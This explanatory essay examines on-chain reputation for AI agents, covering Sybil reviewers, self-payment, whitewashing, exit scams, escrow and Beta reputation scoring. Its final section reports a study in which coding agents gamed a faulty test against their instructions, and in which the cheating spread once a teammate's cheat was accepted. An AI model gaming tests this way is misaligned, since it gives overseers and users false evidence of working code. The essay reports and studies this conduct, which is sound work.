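A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and someone has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet and who first funded that funder. They flagged several reviewers with the same source as a possible Sybil group. They applied the same rule across blockchains, so two wallets could be linked if one address funded one of them on Ethereum and the other on Base.

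| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

According to the study's abstract, the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior", which is a stronger claim than the method supports. Crypto exchanges often pay customers from a few large wallets, so two strangers who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange could share a funder. So could two users of an app that covers its customers' first fees. The team excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but doesn't mention excluding exchanges. Elsewhere the team more carefully calls the groups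 "candidate" campaigns, as do Zhang and colleagues when they cite the figures.

The method can also miss coordination if an operator funds each wallet from a different source or through a smart contract. In one case on Base, the team found that a single operator had funded 80 reviewers through a contract. Each of the 80 wallets posted ten ratings of 100, one for each of ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction. They are very unlikely to be 80 independent customers, but the main count probably omits them because it excludes contracts.

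Reviewers' behaviour gives better evidence than their funding alone. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who posted 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total there. On their busiest day they posted 6,295, an average of one every 14 seconds, so the posting was almost certainly automated. But 73% of their ratings were exactly 70, an odd score to choose for anyone trying to promote an agent.

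The ratings flagged as "Sybil" also affected scores differently on each blockchain. Xiong and colleagues recalculated the scores of agents that had ratings from both flagged and unflagged reviewers. On Ethereum, flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points, and by 15.9 points among agents with a valid file and a listed service. Self-promotion is a plausible explanation, because someone might hire these agents. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged ratings had lowered the median agent's score by 9.1 points, which could mean attacks on competitors or a bot that gives nearly every agent a 70. On Base, the median change was only 0.2 points, and flagged reviewers had rated at least 94% of agents in every category, including those with no registration file. Since there is little reason to promote an agent that customers can't find, these reviewers may have been running automated assessments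 or trying to look active.

For a buyer, the motive behind the ratings matters less than the number of independent opinions. If one source funded all 500 of the translation agent's reviewers, the buyer shouldn't count them as 500 customers, whether the source was a fraudster or an honest monitoring company. But throwing out all 500 ratings, as the last row of the table does, goes too far, because the group could still count as one reviewer. The figures of 77.9% and 86.8% are therefore best read as the shares of agents whose ratings all come from groups of reviewers who may not be independent of one another.

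### Whether the scores carry any information

Even a heavily manipulated score might contain some useful information. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which OB-David posted on an Ethereum research forum, covers Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and finds that agents with more activity on the blockchain tended to have higher adjusted reputations. OB-David takes this as a sign that some real work leaves traces in the registry, but warns that the relationship isn't strictly causal. Busier agents probably have more chances to receive ratings.

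The finding is compatible with widespread manipulation, because an operator that arranges fake ratings may also create a lot of other blockchain activity. Distinguishing fake ratings from genuine ones would require an outside measure of quality, such as refunds or checks of the agents' work, which neither study has.

OB-David's reviewer counts are more informative. Around 95% of agents had never received a rating. Of the 1,652 that had, 1,473 had exactly one reviewer and only 35 had more than four. So even if every rating on Ethereum were genuine, most scores there would be one reviewer's opinion. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) reports similarly few early ratings, 980 from 197 wallets.

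People replying to OB-David pointed out that most work by agents happens off the blockchain, so the registry may show only a small part of the network of trust. OB-David largely agreed, adding that Ethereum's high fees probably push activity to cheaper blockchains such as Base. This could explain why Ethereum has so few ratings, but not why nine in ten reviewers on Base share a funder with someone else.

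Xiong and colleagues also tested whether agents registered on two blockchains scored about equally well on both, as they should if scores measured quality. The correlation between the two scores was 0.05 for the 159 agents they found with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 for the 28 on Ethereum and Base, both too weak to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence, though, because nearly all of the 159 scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to compare. The agents also declared their own links between registrations on different blockchains, and nobody verified them.

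### Better scales, medians and caps

Xiong and colleagues propose a fix for each problem but haven't built or tested any of them. The simplest is a public list of tags that gives each one a unit, a permitted range and a direction, so that software can determine whether a high number is good. The registry would reject anything outside the range. These rules would prevent the rating of 190 and keep revenue separate from quality scores. Some projects already do part of this. For example, Nuwa's modified version of the registry limits all values to between 0 and 100. Typed scales seem worth having even if every reviewer is honest, but the registry would still accept a fake rating of 100.

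Using the median instead of the average makes extreme ratings much less influential. Suppose all 20 of the translation agent's existing ratings are 85. Ten ratings of 100 would raise the average to 90 but leave the median at 85. The operator would need 20 ratings of 100 to push the median past 90, which would cost 5.4 cents on Base instead of 2.7 cents. The median is much harder to shift when an agent has thousands of honest ratings, but very few agents have that many.

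Limiting each reviewer's influence would help against the crudest attacks. On Base, one wallet rated the same agent 1,181 times. With a limit of one rating per wallet, the operator would need 1,181 wallets, which would cost only a little more.

The team therefore also suggests limiting each funder's influence and extending the ban on self-rating to all wallets that share the owner's funding source. This would catch an operator that sends a few cents from its main wallet to ten new ones. But if the rule counts everyone who withdrew from a large exchange as one reviewer, thousands of honest customers will share a single vote. If it exempts exchanges, the operator can fund each new wallet from an exchange, and the wallets will look like those of honest customers. A cap based on verified identity avoids this problem, but it brings back the authority that an open registry was supposed to do without.

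### When an operator pays itself

A review from someone who bought the service should be worth more than a review from a stranger, but proof of payment is currently weak evidence of a purchase because the registry never checks it. On Base, 770 ratings came with such proof, and 92.6% of those were from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed payment doesn't help determine whether a rating is genuine.

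Their own data suggest that many of these payments did take place. Of the 770 ratings, 669 included a code identifying a specific x402 payment, and the team traced all but one to the same escrow contract, which holds a customer's money until an agent finishes the job. Only 57 of the 770 ratings came from unflagged reviewers, so flagged reviewers must have left at least 611 of the ratings with real payments. The published figures don't show whether many of the customers were fake but moved real money, or whether the funding test flagged honest users of one marketplace.

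Xiong and colleagues recommend checking that the money went to the rated agent's registered wallet before the reviewer posted the rating. Applied literally, this check would reject all 668 traced ratings, because the escrow contract pays agents at addresses other than their registered wallets. Some honest customers would also have trouble with it. A developer in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, describes companies that have an outside custodian sign both their payments and their ratings, which makes the custodian look like the customer. Such a company loses its history if it changes custodian.

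Even if the registry solved these problems and verified every payment, the translation operator could still pay its own agent from ten wallets and post ten ratings with valid proof. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) points out that a single operator may control many paying and receiving wallets.

The operator would lose only the fees. At 1.7 cents per payment, plus 0.27 cents to post a rating on Base, ten verified ratings would cost about 20 cents instead of 2.7, and four invoices at five cents each would cover that. The cost might be lower still, because x402 payments usually go through a facilitator, which pays the blockchain fee on the payer's behalf. Requiring proof is still an improvement, since it blocks ratings from competitors who have never paid the agent and raises the price about sevenfold.

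Giving larger payments more weight, which the team also suggested, doesn't fix this, because an operator can send the same $1,000 to its agent ten times and make the agent appear to have earned $10,000. A bond system that another developer advertised in the discussion thread has the same problem. The developer claims that nobody can fake the system's scores because every data point is a transaction on the blockchain. But an operator could hire its own agent 30 times, approve the work each time, and produce a flawless history made entirely of real transactions.

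Self-payment becomes expensive only if some of the money doesn't come back. The escrow contract on Base deducts platform and evaluator fees before it pays the agent. If a marketplace kept 10% of each payment, $10,000 of fake sales would cost the operator $1,000, and a score based on fees paid would be much harder to inflate. But honest agents would pay the same 10%, and buyers would have to trust the marketplace not to refund fees to favoured sellers.

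## Abandoning a bad record and starting again

A customer gives the translation agent $300 to hire a human lawyer to check a contract, and the operator keeps the money. The customer leaves a bad rating, so the operator abandons the name and registers the agent again from a new wallet. The new record is empty, so nobody can tell from it that the operator kept the customer's money. In the 1990s eBay tried to limit this kind of whitewashing by carrying a user's feedback over to any new name. But users could register again with a different email address, as Friedman and Resnick (1999) pointed out in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*.

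A track record can still keep an operator honest when new names are free, because an operator who drops a name also loses its good ratings. How well this works depends on what those ratings are worth and how quickly the operator can replace them.

### How much a record can secure

Suppose an established agent makes a profit of $y$ a day and a newcomer makes $n$. A newcomer needs $T$ days to become established, a new identity costs $c$, and a dollar earned tomorrow is worth $\delta$ dollars today. Cheating pays when the one-off gain $G$ is more than the operator loses by starting again:

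$$G > c + (y-n)\left(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^{T-1}\right).$$

If an established agent makes $10 a day, a newcomer makes $2 and rebuilding the record takes 30 days, an operator that starts again loses $8 a day until then. The total is about $240 if the new identity is free and the operator barely discounts future income. The record therefore gives the operator a good reason not to steal $200, but not enough reason to forgo stealing $300. If rebuilding takes only three days, the loss falls to $24. Impatience matters less, since an operator that values tomorrow's dollar at 99 cents still loses about $208 over the 30 days.

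The gain $G$ is the extra profit an operator makes by cheating instead of doing the job honestly. An operator that can translate an invoice for a fraction of a cent saves almost nothing by not delivering it, so cheating is mainly a danger in jobs where good work is expensive or the agent holds a customer's money. $G$ also includes everything the operator can take before the bad ratings appear, so stealing $30 from each of ten customers on the same afternoon counts as a gain of $300.

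The formula doesn't include an agent's age, so an agent with five years of good ratings still has only $240 to lose if newcomers can catch up with it in a month.

Even $240 may be too high, because the operator doesn't have to rebuild honestly. At the fees given earlier for payments and ratings on Base, 500 self-paid ratings would cost about $10. The operator could also build a good record for a second agent before cheating under the first name. If customers can't tell a manufactured record from a real one, a record can deter cheating only when the gain is less than the cost of the cheapest replacement.

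### Sellers who had to start again

Nobody seems to have measured how hard it is for an AI agent to rebuild its record. The closest evidence comes from online drug markets, where sellers are anonymous and a cheated customer can't go to court. In March 2015 the administrators of Evolution, then the largest of these markets, blocked withdrawals and blamed technical difficulties. Within a week they had taken the site offline and disappeared with about $34 million of their users' bitcoin, in what is called an exit scam.

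Some of Evolution's sellers moved to its main rival, Agora, where they had to open new accounts without ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, identified these sellers by the public encryption keys they used with customers. Their prices fell by up to 9% and recovered after 12 or 13 weeks, about as long as a new seller needs to earn a high rating. The average seller lost about $4,800 in revenue.

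This is good evidence because the sellers lost their ratings through someone else's fraud, not their own bad work. The exact sum is less certain. The same paper estimates that a seller known to be good earned $1,650 a week more than one with a newcomer's rating, which suggests a larger total loss over three months. Only about a tenth of Evolution's sellers made the move, and most of them were highly rated. They could also keep their old keys, which might have helped former customers find them. A seller abandoning its own bad record would have to give up that advantage, so whitewashing probably costs more than $4,800 in such a market.

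Agora also charged about $500 to open a seller account, according to *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (Janetos and Tilly, 2017). The paper found that established sellers with high ratings charged 20% more than those with low ratings, while ratings made no difference to new sellers' prices. Sellers with low ratings tended to leave instead of cutting their prices.

Some sellers who left may have come back under new names. Eschenbaum and Liebert found hardly any sellers with more than one account on the same market, but they could link accounts only through keys and names, and a seller carefully hiding a bad record would change both.

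eBay's sellers also tended to leave when their records were poor. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu found that a seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a decline of 8%. Sellers were more likely to leave the lower their reputation was, and they received more negative ratings than usual just before leaving. That fits sellers who stop making an effort once they plan to go, or who take customers' money on the way out. But a seller who is ill or going bankrupt would also ship late, collect complaints and close, so the pattern doesn't show how many left on purpose.

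### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick asked how much cooperation is possible when anyone can change names for free. In their model, each round pairs up the members of a large population at random, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. After each round, a share $\alpha$ of the players leave permanently and the same number of newcomers arrive, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ a player stays for ten rounds on average. Everyone can see the full history of an opponent's current name.

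When names are permanent, players need only a mild rule: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in the next, when the opponent cheats in return. When new names are free, the cheater comes back as a newcomer and everyone cooperates again.

Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. This works in theory, but in a large population a single mistake or one malicious player would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick therefore looked for arrangements that survive occasional errors, and the best one they found imposes dues on newcomers. In some rounds, veterans cheat the newcomers they meet, and the newcomers have to cooperate anyway.

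To see how often this must happen, consider a veteran who cheats another veteran, gains 1 and returns under a new name. In a round when newcomers pay dues, the new name costs the player 2 if it meets a veteran, who will now cheat it. It costs 1 if the player meets a newcomer, whom it could otherwise have cheated. A share $1-\alpha$ of opponents are veterans, and the player has a chance of $1-\alpha$ of still being in the game. If newcomers pay dues in a share $q$ of rounds, the expected loss is

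$$(1-\alpha)\,q\,\bigl[2(1-\alpha)+\alpha\bigr] = (1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)\,q.$$

This has to be at least 1, so $q$ must be at least $1/[(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)]$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, veterans have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds.

Each time, the pair gets a total of 1 instead of 2. The average payoff per player and round, which would be 1 with full cooperation, falls to

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}.$$

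That is a loss of about 5% when players stay for ten rounds and 11% when they stay for five. Much of the cooperation remains, but markets with many newcomers lose more of it.

Friedman and Resnick then proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large population with occasional errors. A returning cheat looks like a real newcomer, so whatever punishes one also hurts the other. An established name has to be worth clearly more than a new one, and taking from newcomers to give to veterans creates that difference with the least waste, because the veterans at least gain something.

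### More to lose and more to steal

In Friedman and Resnick's game a cheat always gains 1, however good its reputation is, but real customers trust established agents with larger sums. Gatta and colleagues built their model around this, using the two measures of reputation described earlier, level $F$ and maturity $M$, which both run from 0 to 1. After each period, $F$ moves part of the way towards the latest feedback and $M$ moves towards the agent's current amount of activity, so recent work counts for more than old work.

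In the simulations, an agent attracts a share $v = \sqrt{FM}$ of the most business it could attract. An agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of only 0.04 gets a fifth of the business it would get with a full record.

In each period the agent either works honestly or steals. If it works honestly, it earns a fee $f$ on every dollar it handles, minus the cost of doing the work well. If it steals, it takes a share $\theta$ of those dollars, then pays a fixed cost and starts again with almost no reputation.

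When reputations change slowly, an honest agent can expect roughly the same income in every future period. If $\beta$ is what next period's dollar is worth today, that income is worth about $fv/(1-\beta)$, compared with $\theta v$ for stealing. Both grow with $v$, so a better reputation makes stealing more tempting when

$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta},$$

and less tempting when the inequality goes the other way.

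The paper's example values are a 6% fee and a 70% share that the agent could steal. If $\beta$ is 0.9 per month, an agent that handles $1,000 a month has honest business worth $600. If starting again costs $500, stealing brings in $700 and leaves $200, so the agent does better to stay honest. Once its reputation has grown enough to attract $10,000 a month, the honest business is worth $6,000 but stealing leaves $6,500, so the agent does better to steal.

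With a $\beta$ of 0.95, growth instead strengthens an honest agent's reason to stay honest, because each $1,000 of monthly business is then worth $1,200 to it. Gatta and colleagues note that $\beta$ is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often. If so, the most dangerous agents are those that handle large sums for a few occasional customers.

The end of Evolution fits this pattern. The market was known for its stability and professionalism, which presumably helped attract the $34 million that its administrators stole. One case can't show how common this is, and Gatta and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate the model, not to describe a real market. The simple comparison of $\theta$ with $f/(1-\beta)$ also becomes less accurate when reputations change quickly. The model describes someone who weighs profits, today usually the operator. It doesn't address whether language models themselves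 respond to such incentives.

The model also suggests that some thieves will keep their names. Stealing is more attractive when part of the old reputation survives it. If the translation agent has 500 perfect ratings and then receives a zero for stealing $300, its average falls only to 99.8%. For ratings to deter theft, a market has to make a proven theft count for much more than one bad job in 501.

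### Stakes and entry fees

A stake adds to what the operator can lose. In the model, it is a fixed share of the money the agent handles, and the operator forfeits it after misconduct. Suppose the agent with $10,000 of monthly business must deposit 20%, or $2,000. Stealing now brings in $5,000 before the cost of starting again. If tying up the deposit costs the operator 3% a month, its monthly income falls from $600 to $540, and the honest business is worth $5,400. Running the business honestly is again worth more than stealing, and would be at any volume.

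An operator that cares only about this month would need a much larger stake, about 61% of the money it handles. A reputation can therefore replace part of the stake if the operator expects to stay in business.

The stake in the example costs the honest agent a tenth of its fees. It can also make the agent's work worse, because extra business earns less, so the operator has less reason to spend money on winning it. Gatta and colleagues prove that, among agents that always stay honest, a larger stake never increases effort and may reduce it. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents stealing. If tying up the deposit cost more than the agent earned in fees, honest work would lose money and the stake could defeat its own purpose, but they leave that case to future work.

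Someone also has to decide when an operator forfeits its stake. A program can check whether money arrived at an address, but it can't easily tell whether a translator mistranslated a contract through carelessness or fraud. For Friedman and Resnick, the advantage of an entry fee was that everyone pays it at the start, so no one has to judge their conduct.

An entry fee raises $c$ in the rule for when cheating pays. With a fee of $500 like Agora's, the record in the example would secure $740 instead of $240. An honest newcomer making $2 a day for 30 days and $10 a day afterwards would need 74 days to earn the fee back.

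The right fee also differs from one operator to another. In Friedman and Resnick's example, poor players value a dollar 100 times as much as rich ones. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the fee would have to be about $111 to stop rich players from cheating and paying it again. Poor players can expect to gain at most $10 over the whole game, so they would stay out. A fee that someone running one agent from a laptop can afford may not deter a fraudster with a large budget.

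### Holding the money until the work is done

Escrow reduces what an agent can steal, so it depends less on the agent having something to lose. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow on Ethereum. The customer locks the payment in a program on the blockchain, and the agent submits its work. An evaluator named at the start then either approves the work, which pays the agent, or rejects it, which refunds the customer. If nobody decides before a deadline, the customer can get the money back.

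The translation agent can no longer take a fee and vanish, but the evaluator can cheat instead, and nobody can appeal against its decision. The standard lets customers evaluate their own jobs, so a dishonest customer could take a good translation, reject it and get a refund. An evaluator colluding with the agent could approve a bad one. Crapis and colleagues suggest using reputation or stakes to choose evaluators for valuable jobs. A developer in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8183*, proposes evaluator stakes with the same condition as before, that the loss has to exceed the gain from corruption.

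Escrow also protects only the money that stays in it. In one of the standard's examples, an agent converts a customer's digital currency into another kind. The program holds the agent's service fee but passes the customer's capital to the agent, which is supposed to deposit the converted money later. If the agent disappears before doing so, the refund the standard describes covers only the fee. The $300 for the lawyer would be exposed in the same way.

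Evolution's administrators also stole money from its escrow accounts. A blockchain program can be written so that nobody has that power, but the standard's reference code lets an administrator replace the program. Customers of a market that copied the code unchanged would still have to trust the administrator.

Escrow makes little sense for a one-cent payment. The simplest job takes five separate steps: creating it, setting a price, locking the money, submitting the work and approving it. If each step cost as much as posting a rating on Base, the five would cost about 1.35 cents, plus the evaluator's fee. One developer testing *ERC-8183* switched from a percentage to a fixed fee per evaluation for small jobs, presumably because 5% of a cent is too little to pay an evaluator. The reference code also sets every deadline more than five minutes ahead, which is a long wait for software buying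 a single weather report. A buyer is better off risking the cent and avoiding the seller in future if the report doesn't arrive.

### Limits that grow with the record

A customer can also limit how much money an agent holds. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reputation score doesn't set such a limit by itself, and that software that turns a high score directly into a payment can lose any amount. Their system, AgentValve, sets limits through links between accounts, but a customer can also base a limit on what the agent would lose by starting again.

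In the earlier example, an agent makes $2 a day until it is 30 days old and $10 a day after that. If it cheats on day 10 and returns under a new name, it reaches the higher income ten days later than it would have, which costs it $80. The safe limit therefore rises by $8 a day:

| Age of the agent | Cost of starting again | Most it should hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $8 | $8 |
| 10 days | $80 | $80 |
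| 30 days | $240 | $240 |
| 5 years | $240 | $240 |

The limit should stop rising on day 30, because the operator's loss from abandoning the record stops growing then. If a market keeps raising the limit as the agent gets older, it gives the operator an incentive to run an exit scam. The limit also has to apply to the total amount the agent holds at once, or the agent could take $240 from each of 50 customers. If an operator can manufacture an equally good record for $10, the safe limit is $10 at any age.

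Higher limits can increase an agent's income, which gives it more to lose and justifies raising the limits further. Whether the potential loss grows as fast as the temptation to cheat depends on the comparison in Gatta and colleagues' model. ERC-8183 lets a market attach its own rules to a job, such as extra safeguards for agents with poor reputations, so a market could use it to enforce these limits automatically.

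Friedman and Resnick thought that starting newcomers on small jobs was less efficient than having them pay dues to veterans, since work that newcomers don't get to do benefits nobody. But the players in their model are all equally capable. In a market where some translation agents are bad at translating, starting newcomers on small jobs has the benefit of helping customers find out which ones are bad.

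### The cost to honest newcomers

The $240 loss that deters cheats also falls on every honest newcomer during its first 30 days. Shortening that period to three days would save each newcomer $216, but an established agent that cheated and started again would then lose only $24. As long as customers can't tell honest newcomers from returning cheats, they can't make starting out easier for newcomers without also making it easier for cheats to return.

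The kind of disadvantage newcomers face still matters. When the sellers from Evolution cut their prices on Agora, their customers got cheaper goods. Refusing to deal with newcomers at all hurts them and benefits nobody. Suspicion of newcomers also does harm where no money is involved. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies, in which someone claiming to be a 15-year-old mother deceived the others for months. Many parents stopped posting afterwards. The group began checking that members were parents of premature babies, and the distrust put off some newcomers.

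A month of low income while waiting for customers may do less harm to a software agent than to a human translator with rent to pay. A large company can easily afford the wait, but an operator with a single agent may run out of money or give up.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is to give each person only one free name per setting, such as an auction site. They describe how an intermediary could issue these names without learning who uses which one. An applicant puts a letter with the new name into an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which the applicant can show to others as proof. Encryption can do the same electronically.

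People could still use ordinary names, but others would distrust them, since anyone planning to behave well would choose a permanent one. Real newcomers would no longer suffer because of the cheats. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation, even when some players are much poorer than others.

For AI agents, the permanent name would have to belong to the operator and cover all its agents, like the company codes that ANS accepts. Friedman and Resnick expected that most people would be very reluctant to lend their names, but the trade in verified accounts suggests that some would lend theirs for a few dollars.

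An operator could be limited to one name within a single translation market or across all agent markets. A wider limit makes a bad record harder to escape but reduces privacy more. An operator who made honest mistakes early on also couldn't start afresh. In the model, players punish a cheat for only one round and then forgive it. A market with permanent names could similarly let old bad ratings fade after a long run of good work, which would give the operator a reason to improve instead of trying to get a second name.

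## Predicting future conduct from past conduct

Suppose that 300 real customers have each paid the translation agent $1 for a job and liked the result, and that the operator has never sold the account or changed the agent. This record is about as good as they get, but a customer still has to use it to predict how well the agent will do the next job.

A standard way of doing this is the Beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). It starts by treating every possible success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After $r$ good ratings and $s$ bad ones, the chance that the next job goes well is

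$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

A newcomer therefore starts at 50%. An agent with seven good ratings and one bad one gets 8/10, and the translation agent gets 301/302, or 99.7%. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each success rate is given the ratings. The curve narrows as ratings come in, so 700 good ratings out of 800 leave much less doubt than seven out of eight.

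The formula assumes that each agent has the same probability of success on every job, regardless of how earlier jobs turned out. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) spells out this strong assumption.

If that is true, a customer can also work out how bad the agent might still be. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 jobs without a failure, and a worse agent has a smaller chance. After $n$ clean jobs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

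$$1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is about 1% for 300 jobs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same formula to check how often an AI model could pass an exam question without human help. Ten clean runs establish only that a rate is below 26%, and it takes 29 to get below 10%.

A customer who buys $1 translations from an agent with a 1% failure rate loses an average of one cent per job, which is easy to tolerate. On a single $10,000 job, the average loss is $100, but the customer will actually lose either nothing or $10,000. Reducing the expected loss on that job to one cent would require a failure rate of one in a million, and demonstrating that rate would take about three million jobs without a failure.

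### Honest on small jobs, dishonest on a large one

Even three million clean $1 jobs would help predict a $10,000 job only if it had the same chance of going wrong, and a dishonest operator can choose which jobs go wrong. Jøsang and Ismail describe an early case on eBay in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings, partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just in time. The honest sales were real, but they were a poor guide to whether the painting was genuine.

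In economics, Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who has to decide whether to trust a person with unknown motives. That person becomes credible through reliable service, and in some situations can then benefit from exploiting that credibility. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) thought internet sellers had less reason to be trustworthy than corner shops, because online markets are so large that a seller can do well for a while without repeat customers.

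An AI agent can build a good record in hours through many small transactions and then exploit it in one large one. Hu and colleagues call this "speed washing." It is a form of reputation farming, which means building a record quickly through many easy or low-value actions. People can also build a record and then exploit it, but much more slowly. One contributor did useful work on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, for more than two years before hiding a backdoor in it.

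Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested the strategy of delivering cheap goods and cheating on expensive ones in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. Buyers shared their experiences truthfully. Under the Beta reputation system, sellers who used this strategy earned 126% as much as honest sellers, while those who cheated at random half the time earned only 63% as much.

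The main reason is that the version they tested counted every sale equally. Under another system, which Kerr and Cohen designed themselves, sellers had to put up trust points in proportion to the value of each sale and lost them if they cheated. Selective cheats earned only 35% as much as honest sellers under that system. A third of the simulated sellers were selective cheats, presumably far more than in most real markets. But Kerr and Cohen did not tune the cheating strategy, so a determined cheat might do better.

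Jøsang and Ismail had in fact allowed for giving valuable transactions more weight. One way to do this is to measure each past job as a fraction of the job the customer is considering. For a $10,000 job, each $1 job then counts as one ten-thousandth of a rating, and 300 of them add up to 0.03. The agent's score is

$$\frac{0.03+1}{0.03+2} \approx 50.7\%,$$

barely better than a newcomer's. For another $1 job, it is still 99.7%.

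This seems about right as a measure of honesty, because an operator who hopes to steal $10,000 will do $300 worth of honest work first. It is too harsh as a measure of skill, because an agent that has translated 300 invoices correctly has shown that it can translate invoices, whatever it charged. A customer could use the ordinary score to judge whether the agent can do the job and the weighted score to judge whether it can be trusted with the money.

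### Forgetting old evidence

A fixed success rate is also a poor assumption if the agent changes. Hu and colleagues criticise the Beta system for explicitly assuming that behaviour stays the same over time, but the words they quote closely match a later description of the system by ElSalamouny and colleagues. Jøsang and Ismail, who proposed the system, warned that an agent may change its behaviour and included a way to give old ratings less weight.

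Changes to an AI agent can have large effects. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four similar versions, and the strictest score estimates how often a model would answer all four correctly four times each. On this score, Claude Fable 5.1 got 50% and its successor, Fable 5.2, got 74%. Raising the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers took Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 35% to 68%. An operator could lower that setting to save money while keeping the same model, instructions and tools.

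The provider, rather than the operator, may change the model an agent runs on. Before the tests began, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so an agent that requested the old model would have received answers from the new one.

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new rating, the system multiplies the earlier counts by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the latest rating counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. However long the record gets, the weights never add up to more than $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is ten in this example. ElSalamouny and colleagues put the limit at about eight ratings' worth of certainty, though their formula also gives ten.

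The table shows what the customer gains and loses. The upper bounds are approximate because they treat ten ratings' worth of weight as ten full ratings.

| Forgetting factor | Most evidence the record can hold | Upper bound on failure rate if every job went well | Score after 300 good ratings and then 10 bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing forgotten) | No limit | 1% after 300 jobs | 96% |
| 0.99 | 100 ratings | 3% | 89% |
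| 0.9 | 10 ratings | 26% | 37% |

With a factor of 0.9, customers find out quickly that an agent has become unreliable. But an agent with a perfect record could still have a one-in-four chance of failing each job, and further successes would never rule that out.

Choosing the factor is mostly guesswork. ElSalamouny and colleagues mention a proposal to set it at $1-1/m$, where $m$ is the number of jobs over which behaviour stays roughly the same, but the proposal didn't include a way to estimate $m$. They prefer to model an agent as switching between hidden states, each with its own failure rate. In their example, the agent is reliable in one state, which has a 1% chance of ending after each job, and fails 95% of the time in the other. This model is more realistic, but the customer has to estimate more from the same ratings. A record of 300 good jobs doesn't show whether the agent has another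 state or how badly it would behave in it.

Customers can avoid most of this loss if they know when an agent changed. They could keep every rating at full weight until the operator announces a new version, then count the 300 old ratings as, say, ten. After 90 good jobs, the new version would have the equivalent of 100 ratings. This depends on the operator announcing the change, because the ratings are attached to an identifier and stay there when the configuration behind it changes.

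### The same agent in a different setting

An unchanged agent can also do one job reliably but repeatedly fail at a very similar one. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, the five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to get all 16 answers in a set right. If each answer had carried the same independent 3% risk of failure, the average would have been about 60%. The failures were therefore concentrated on particular questions.

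Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. When a leading model failed a set, it usually had trouble with only one of the four versions. Pictures were harder than text, with the top nine models scoring 83–97% on text-only sets and 64–89% on sets with images. A translation agent with a perfect record on typed invoices could therefore do much worse on photographed ones, and nobody could tell from its 99.7% score.

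These figures show that a single success rate can be a bad summary of a model's abilities. They don't measure how often models fail at ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

Behaviour can also depend on what other agents have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to produce the wrong answer needed to pass that test.

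When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams, where each could open a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that found only honest work in the file, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that found a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. An agent's behaviour when working alone was a very poor guide to its behaviour in a team where a teammate's cheating had already been accepted.

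One extra sentence made a large difference even to agents working alone, without a teammate's example. When Vaid told them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Rejecting a cheat also didn't fully stop other agents from copying it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

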